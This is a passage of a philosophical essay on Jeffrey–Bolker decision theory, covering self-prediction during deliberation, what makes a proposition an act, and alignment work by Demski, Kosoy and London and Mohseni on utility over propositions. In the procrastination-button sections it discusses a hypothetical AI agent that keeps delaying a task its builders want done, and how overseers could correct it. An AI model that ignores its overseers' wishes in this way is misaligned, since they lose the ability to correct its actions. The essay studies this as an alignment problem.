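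According to the reply, richness requires only that the model include whatever probability the agent actually has, even a badly founded one. On this view, a theorist must still first give "today" a precise meaning, and some cases may have no stable probability.

Assigning probabilities to your own choices removes part of the puzzle, though nobody in the discussion makes this point. Suppose you think today is equally likely to be any of the seven days. The probability that envelope 1 contains the money today is 1/14 given that you choose it, and 13/14 given that you choose envelope 2. If you think you are equally likely to choose either, your overall probability for envelope 1 is 0.5, which is coherent. By Jeffrey's rule each choice is worth 100/14, or about $7.14 a day, which correctly adds up to $50 over the week. The instability returns if you hold the position of the money fixed and ask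 whether to switch, as with Skyrms's mean demon. We also still need possibilities that specify which day it is, as well as what happens during the week.

### Whether a deliberating agent can predict her own choice

This solution would not satisfy Spohn or the philosopher Isaac Levi, who both hold that a person deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to her options. They claim that such probabilities have no useful role in deliberation, and we have already seen Spohn's reason. Levi explains in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that neither of them thinks the probabilities are incoherent in themselves, without further assumptions.

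Spohn also argues from betting. Take the walker with the second set of utilities from the start of this account, for whom taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it 4.4. Suppose that money and comfort are measurable on one scale, and that someone offers her a bet that she will take the umbrella. She will accept any bet that gains her more than 0.4, since she can take the umbrella and be sure of winning. So she will risk 1 to gain 1, or 99 to gain 1. Accepting the first bet would normally show that her probability of taking the umbrella is at least 0.5, and accepting the second that it is at least 0.99. Spohn concludes that we can learn nothing about her probability for her own act from betting odds, and that she therefore has none.

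Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, replies that offering the bet changes the probability it is supposed to measure. Before the offer, the agent may have thought it unlikely that she would take the umbrella. The argument also applies to acts she will choose next year, which philosophers on Spohn's side usually allow her to predict. Hájek makes both points too, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. Rabinowicz adds that these probabilities have a modest use, since they let the agent spend less time thinking about options she is unlikely to choose.

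Levi's best argument, which does not depend on betting, concerns an agent who knows which of her options is best and is certain that she will choose rationally. She must give every other option probability zero. But Levi thinks she cannot regard an option as available if she is certain that she will not take it. Only the best option remains, so principles of rational choice never rule anything out and cannot guide her. Frederic Schick showed in 1979 that the same problem arises if she knows what rule she follows, even if she does not believe she is rational. Skyrms and Jeffrey had noticed the same difficulty, and Skyrms wrote that decision theory must walk a tightrope between too much self-knowledge and too little.

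The main reply is that an agent who is still deliberating does not yet know which option is best. Suppose the walker gives rain a probability of 0.6 and thinks she has a 0.9 chance of hearing a forecast that is always right. She will take the umbrella only if she hears that it will rain, so her probability for taking it is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. She can have this probability even if she is certain that she is rational, because she does not know what she will learn. Her probability becomes 0 or 1 only when she has nothing more to learn.

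Joyce and Hájek also reject Levi's second step. Hájek argues that you can be certain you will choose the red wine and still be able to choose the white. Joyce argues that your certainty about your own act rests on your decision, which you can change by reconsidering, unlike the weather. Herrmann objects that this gives the agent the power to do something she is certain she will not do, which violates austerity. He also thinks that Spohn and Levi violate richness by leaving her acts out of the model. He accepts Levi's conclusion only for the very end of deliberation, when nothing is left to choose.

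Herrmann's objection to Joyce relies on the stronger form of austerity, so it holds only if that demand is justified. But users of Jeffrey's framework do not have to settle whether it is. They need probabilities for acts during deliberation, and Levi's argument does not apply to those.

### What makes a proposition an act

Jeffrey's theory does not specify which propositions an agent thinks she can make true, so we have to supply the list. A footnote in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* acknowledges this, attributing to Herrmann the view that the framework needs more to represent how an agent comes to see something as under her control. The framework is therefore not yet rich enough by its own standard.

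Herrmann proposes a test, which he calls desirability tracking. An agent regards a set of options as fully under her control only if two conditions hold:

- For each option, she might learn something that makes it the most desirable, or it is already the most desirable if she learns nothing. In either case, her probability for the option would then be 1.
- Nothing she might learn would make an option the most desirable without raising its probability to 1.

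The walker meets the condition. If it rains, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 2, and she is certain to take it if she learns that it will rain. If she learns nothing, leaving it is more desirable, and she is certain to leave it. The weather does not meet the condition, because news that made rain more desirable to her would not make it more likely. For someone who can only try to do something, Herrmann gives a weaker condition, under which the probability of doing it rises without reaching 1.

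He assumes that the agent has a unique probability function, and leaves open how far he needs this assumption. He doesn't need it for full control, because the test depends only on the order of desirabilities and on which propositions are certain, and exchanging probability for desirability changes neither.

But the test gives the wrong result in a case very like the first. Suppose the walker has her original utilities, so that taking the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather and leaving it is worth 10 if it is dry and 0 if it rains. She now takes the umbrella unless she hears that it will be dry. "I leave my umbrella" is therefore good news, with desirability 10, because she leaves it only when she knows that it will be dry. If she misses the forecast, leaving the umbrella is still the more desirable proposition, but she is certain to take it. She fails the second condition, although she controls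 the umbrella as well as before.

This is the old confusion of what an act indicates with what it causes. Herrmann suggests that we might replace the conditional probabilities in his test with causal ones, and leaves open whether to replace the desirabilities too. The walker's case suggests that we should replace both, since by the causal rule leaving the umbrella is worth only 4 when she has heard nothing. But the exchange can change which act the causal rule ranks higher, so a causal version of the test would need a unique probability function after all.

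## Preferences over propositions in place of a utility function in alignment theory

Researchers in AI alignment try to make artificial agents pursue the goals that people intend, and they often model such an agent as maximising a utility function. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that many of them assume this function must be defined on complete physical worlds. He prefers Jeffrey's approach, in which the agent attaches desirabilities directly to the propositions it can think about.

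### Reductive utility

Demski calls his target "reductive utility". It combines three claims:

- A possible world is a physical configuration of the universe, such as the positions of all its particles at all times, and an agent's beliefs are about which of these worlds is actual.
- The agent's preferences come from a function that assigns a number to each world.
- A computer program could calculate that number from a full description of the world, to any accuracy we ask for.

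He admits that he may be attacking a straw man, but each claim is tempting. The third, for example, seems to follow because the agent has to use the function when it chooses. The second has the surprising consequence that once we know all the physical facts, nothing about value can remain uncertain. The function must therefore identify everything the agent cares about from the physical description. If the agent cares about beauty, the function must include a way to recognise beauty in an arrangement of particles.

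On this view, the agent has to work out the desirabilities of propositions from the values of worlds, whereas in Jeffrey's theory it can start with the propositions. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

### When the agent's physics changes

Suppose we want an agent to protect trees, and we define its utility function over arrangements of atoms. If it then learns that the world consists of quantum fields, the function no longer applies to anything the agent believes exists. Alignment researchers call this an ontological crisis. People seem to avoid it, since learning about quarks doesn't change whether they want to swim.

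In Jeffrey's framework, "I swim" and "there are quarks" have equal standing, because the agent infers both from experience. When the swimmer hears about quarks, she can divide "I swim" according to what the quarks in the water do. Like any other division, this leaves its desirability unchanged, unless the new physics gives her a reason to feel differently about swimming. She never has to derive the value of a swim from the values of quarks. Demski also gives the argument we saw for Bolker's atomless algebra, that nobody ever finishes describing a world.

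A critical reviewer commenting under the post accepts that changing physics is a real problem but finds only a hint of a solution in the framework. A full solution would specify the language in which the agent builds its propositions and how observations change their desirabilities, and would include a proof that the resulting agent behaves well. Jeffrey's rules for revising beliefs apply to propositions already in the algebra, but they don't determine what probability or desirability the swimmer should give a proposition about quarks when she first hears of them.

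The reviewer also thinks the problem can be solved without giving up utility functions, and cites Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). In this theory, each hypothesis concerns both physical states and computations. One hypothesis may describe the physical states as atoms and another as fields, but the computations are the same for both. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the universe carries out. A utility function that depends on computations therefore keeps its meaning when the physics changes, just as a chess program is the same program on any computer.

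The theory replaces ordinary expected values with infra-Bayesian ones, which allow for uncertainty that no single probability function describes. The reviewer grants that it has caveats, chiefly a "monotonicity principle", under which, roughly, the agent cannot count running an extra computation as bad. Even so, it shows that a utility function can still apply when the physics changes. It does this by no longer defining utility on physical configurations alone, so it also gives up part of the view that Demski attacks.

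One commenter suggests a simpler way to keep the utility function, which is to give the agent a fixed model of the large-scale things it values, such as people, and have it treat physics as a more detailed account of how those things behave. Demski replies that human values move between several pictures of the world, such as an economist's and a hippie's, and that we may never finish reconciling them. The commenter sees no reason to expect mathematics to reconcile them, since human preferences are only partly coherent.

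### The button

Demski uses the procrastination paradox to object to the claim that utility is computable. You have to push a button, on any day you like. Pushing it is worth 10 on any day, and never pushing it is worth −10. So on any given day, you are happy to leave it until tomorrow.

We can describe each possible history as an endless string of digits, with 0 for each day before you push and 1 for the day you do. A program can search the string for a 1 and print 10 when it finds one. But if you never push, it searches forever and prints nothing.

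No program can do better. Suppose a program could calculate the utility of every history to within 1. Given the string of zeros, it would have to stop and print a number no higher than −9 after reading only finitely many digits, say none past the first thousand. Given a string that starts with a thousand zeros followed by a 1, it would read the same digits and print the same number, although the right answer is 10.

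We could try to avoid this by putting an extra digit at the front of each history, 1 if you ever push and 0 if you don't, so that the program only has to read that digit. But then a 1 followed by endless zeros describes no possible history. Demski challenges his critics to find an encoding that makes the utility computable, covers every history and has no meaningless strings.

If we must also be able to work out from the description what happens on each day, we can show that there is no such description. This argument is not Demski's. If such a description existed, finitely many digits would be enough to recognise any history in which you push, and we could then find the day by reading on. By König's lemma, a standard result about branching sequences, this search would have a maximum length, since otherwise we could construct, digit by digit, a string on which it never ended. The strings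 could therefore represent only finitely many days for pushing, and they would not cover every history.

Defenders of reductive utility can welcome this result, because it rules out both a preference that leads to paradox and the unbounded utilities of the St Petersburg gamble. But not minding when you do something, as long as you do it eventually, seems an intelligible preference, and Demski would rather give up the requirement that utility be computable than rule this preference out.

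### Estimates that change from day to day

The agent does not need to evaluate a whole history to decide what to do today. In Demski's example, it gives probability 1/2 to never pushing, 1/4 to pushing on the first day, 1/8 to the second, 1/16 to the third, and so on. As days pass without a push, it updates its probability of ever pushing.

| Days without a push | Probability of ever pushing | Desirability of T |
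|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

After n days the probability is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). Pushing today always has desirability 10, so an agent that follows Jeffrey's rule pushes on the first day. Every number the agent uses is computable, although the function from histories to utilities is not.

This does not show that the utility function doesn't exist, since the desirabilities in the table are averages of 10 and −10. Demski grants that we could do the same calculation in ordinary probability theory, and in a later reply he says he set up a "false dichotomy" to illustrate three separate points. The first two are that we can define beliefs on propositions without first defining worlds, and that we can do the same for utility. The third is that an uncomputable utility function looks strange if it is basic, but less so if it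 is only what would justify the agent's expectations.

### Logical induction and procrastinating for ever

The agent's own program may determine whether it will ever push the button. If it knows its program, the answer is a mathematical fact that it may be unable to work out. Jeffrey's framework cannot represent this uncertainty because logically equivalent propositions are the same member of the algebra, so an agent that knows its program would have to give pushing a probability of 0 or 1.

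Demski therefore prefers a framework called logical induction. The reasoner gives probabilities to sentences, including mathematical ones it has not yet settled, and revises them as it computes more. For example, it may give a probability of 0.1 to a particular distant digit of π being 7. Its probabilities need not obey all the usual laws at every moment, but they must not be too easy to exploit. Roughly, no quickly computable betting strategy can win unlimited money from them while risking only a limited amount. Utility is then a quantity that the agent keeps estimating, and the agent doesn't need a function from worlds to numbers.

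In the original button example, such an agent pushes if it has any doubt that it will push later, since waiting cannot earn it more than 10. But suppose it gets a bonus of 0.1 each day it waits. If it assigns probability q to pushing later, waiting today is worth 20q − 10 + 0.1, counting only today's bonus. This is more than 10 if q is above 0.995, so the agent waits if it is 99.9 per cent sure it will push later.

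If the agent's probabilities follow a fixed pattern like the one in the table, with some positive probability for never pushing, each day of waiting makes it less confident that it will ever push, and eventually it pushes. Logical induction does not guarantee this, because it does not ensure that a reasoner's beliefs about uncomputable questions, such as whether a program ever stops, will approach the truth. The agent's confidence could stay above 0.995 forever while it never pushes.

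Demski accepts this risk. The agent has examined its own decision-making as well as it can, and he thinks its belief that it will stop procrastinating is coherent, though false. But the people who built the agent might object strongly to its procrastination, so he counts this as an alignment problem and asks how they could give feedback that prevents the mistake. In the comments on the post, he says that nobody has a foolproof way to tell whether an agent will procrastinate forever, so people have to judge. If they look at what the agent is doing and tell it to push the button now, he considers it misaligned.

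He also remarks there that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework does not require probabilities to add up over infinitely many days, since an agent can't check this by looking at finitely many of its beliefs. Jeffrey's rule doesn't require it, because the rule involves only two propositions at a time, but Bolker's continuity axiom does. Without this requirement, an agent could be certain that it would push some day while giving each day probability zero, so no amount of waiting would weaken its confidence.

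### When the expectation itself is uncomputable

The reviewer sees little reason to allow uncomputable utility functions before we understand the computable ones better. A commenter adds that functions like the one in the button example may leave the agent with no best policy. Suppose that pushing on day t is worth 10 − 1/t. Pushing is worth 9.99 on day 100 and 9.999 on day 1,000, so a later day is always better, but never pushing is worth −10. Demski suggests that the agent should then try to limit how far it falls short. He wants to cover as many rational preferences as possible, in case some human preferences are like this, though he admits that he has not tested whether this leads to better guarantees.

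The reviewer's strongest argument is that desirabilities can be uncomputable too. Suppose someone chooses a computer program at random by tossing a fair coin for each digit, and the button goes down on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. We can calculate the probability for each day by running every possible program for n steps, since a program can read at most n digits in that time. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program stops, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute.

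If the probabilities for the first million days add up to 0.4, we know that the probability is at least 0.4, but in general we cannot calculate how much the remaining days will add. The desirability of T is 20 times this probability, minus 10, so it is uncomputable as well. Demski's agent could compute its expectations only because he gave it probabilities with a simple formula for the remaining days.

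A computable utility function would avoid this problem. Suppose instead that pushing on day t is worth 20 × 0.99ᵗ − 10, so that a late push is worth little more than never pushing. Days after the thousandth then add less than 0.001 to the expected value, and we can calculate the expected value as accurately as we like, even for the random program. But this agent wants to push as early as possible, which is a different preference from the original.

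Moving from worlds to propositions does not by itself make expectations computable. Logical induction helps because the reasoner needs only a current estimate of Chaitin's constant, which it can improve without knowing how close it is. But someone with an ordinary utility function could use such estimates too, so Demski's case for propositions is stronger on changing physics than on computability. He claims that the framework covers more agents than the usual one does among those whose probabilities and desirabilities are computable, though he says he has not shown this in detail.

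### Refining one's values

Alex John London and Aydin Mohseni supply part of what the reviewer asked for in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025). They model how an agent, which may be a person, an institution or an AI system, adds new distinctions to a Jeffrey–Bolker representation.

The agent begins with a list of available acts and an algebra containing only some of the propositions it could consider. To refine an act A, it thinks of a new distinction and replaces A with two more specific acts, "A and B₁" and "A and B₂". This may change its probability for A, but the ratios between its probabilities for the other acts stay the same.

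In their example, an arborist and a baker are in conflict over a rare orange they found together. Each can agree to divide it, or fight for all of it and risk getting nothing. At first, any gain for one seems to be a loss for the other. But when they consider how to divide it, they discover that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind for pastries. If each takes the part they mainly want, both do better than they expected to from a division.

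London and Mohseni prove that refining the best available act has positive expected value under two main assumptions. The first is a reflection principle, by which the act's present desirability to the agent equals the value the agent expects it to have after refinement. The second is that the agent thinks the two more specific acts produced by refinement might turn out to differ in value. The theorem also assumes that refining the act does not itself reduce value.

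Suppose dividing the orange is the arborist's best option and she gives it desirability 5. She thinks reflection is equally likely to reveal nothing important, leaving every division worth 5, or to reveal two equally probable ways to divide it, worth 8 and 2. Both possibilities average 5, so she satisfies the reflection principle. But if she discovers the two ways, she can choose the better one, so her expected value after refining is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5. The proof is general because the better of two unequal options is worth more than their average.

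If each refinement carries a penalty, the agent should continue while the expected gain is at least as large as the penalty, provided that the gains keep shrinking towards zero. With gains of 1.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 and a penalty of 0.2, it should refine three times. Refinement may also resolve a conflict between two values without the agent having to weigh them against each other. Someone torn between honesty and compassion may realise that she can tell a friend the truth gently and in private, which might serve both values better than her other options.

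The theorem requires the agent to be able to choose between the refined acts. In the swimming example, the best refinement is swimming without cramp, but nobody can decide to do that. London and Mohseni allow for this by limiting acts to what the agent can control. But Jeffrey's framework does not itself specify which propositions the agent can control.

Their model also only partly solves the problem of changing physics, because every refinement subdivides an act within a larger algebra that already contains every conceivable proposition. The agent can add concepts, but the model doesn't cover cases where the agent discovers that one of its old concepts was confused.

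The result extends to conflicts between two people. In a bargaining model, the arborist and the baker might each get half of what they want at first, and then all of it once they divide the seeds and rind separately. The general theorem is that both people gain on average if they may care about the parts of the good to different degrees. It uses John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two people's gains.

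The proof relies on the claim that neither person's payoff can fall when more agreements become possible, but this is not always true of Nash's solution. Suppose two people can reach payoffs of (0, 1), (0.7, 0.7) and (1, 0), or any mixture of these. Nash's solution is (0.7, 0.7), where the product of the payoffs is 0.49. If (1, 0.6) also becomes possible, its product is 0.6, so it becomes the solution, and the second person's payoff falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The theorem may still hold in their model, but it needs a different argument.

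### Whether the probabilities need to be unique

Non-uniqueness does not affect the choices of Demski's agent if it follows Jeffrey's rule, but it does affect the feedback he wants people to give the agent. If the agent keeps putting off pushing the button, its overseers would like to know whether it wrongly expects to push it later or doesn't much care if it never does.

We can apply Bolker's theorem to the agent that gets a bonus of 0.1 for waiting today. Suppose it gives probability 0.5 to pushing today and is 99.9 per cent sure that it will push later if it waits. If we set the desirability of T to 0, we can use the theorem's transformation with c = −16.

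| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push today | 0.5 | −0.04 | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| Wait, and push later | 0.4995 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| Wait, and never push | 0.0005 | −19.94 | 0.16 | −0.06 |

On the first description, the agent dreads never pushing but is almost certain that it will eventually push. On the second, it thinks it will probably never push if it waits, but it would hardly mind. On both descriptions it prefers waiting to pushing today, and all its other preferences between propositions are the same too. So its overseers cannot learn from these preferences whether to correct its beliefs or its values.

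In the discussion of *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, Demski welcomes this "wiggle room" between probability and preference as true to experience. The wiggle room does not arise in logical induction, which starts with the reasoner's probabilities rather than deriving them from preferences. Someone with access to those probabilities could tell the two descriptions apart. Kosoy and Appel's theory also takes beliefs and utilities as separate starting points.

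London and Mohseni use Bolker's theorem, but they describe its non-uniqueness as only a choice of zero and unit for utility, with a matching rescaling of probability. Bolker proved a wider non-uniqueness. Suppose an act is level with T, at desirability 0, and the agent thinks refinement is equally likely to raise its desirability to 5 or lower it to −5. The reflection principle holds, since the average is 0. If we exchange with c = 0.1, these desirabilities become 3.33 and −10, which average −3.33, and the principle fails. Changing the probabilities of the two results of refinement to 0.75 and 0.25 restores it, but this requires including those results in the agent's algebra, and London and Mohseni put them in a separate probability space. If the results are included, the theorem for a single agent holds under every exchange.

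Their results about conflicts need more than this. In one of them, a player in a zero-sum game refines an act, and on average this creates an outcome that is better for the two players together. The players may choose their acts at random, so they have to value gambles with fixed probabilities, and the exchange can change whether such a gamble is worth taking, as we saw with Eve's coin toss. The theorem also adds the two players' utilities, and the bargaining theorem multiplies their gains. These calculations make sense only if something besides preferences between propositions, such as Joyce's judgments of likelihood, fixes each person's probabilities.
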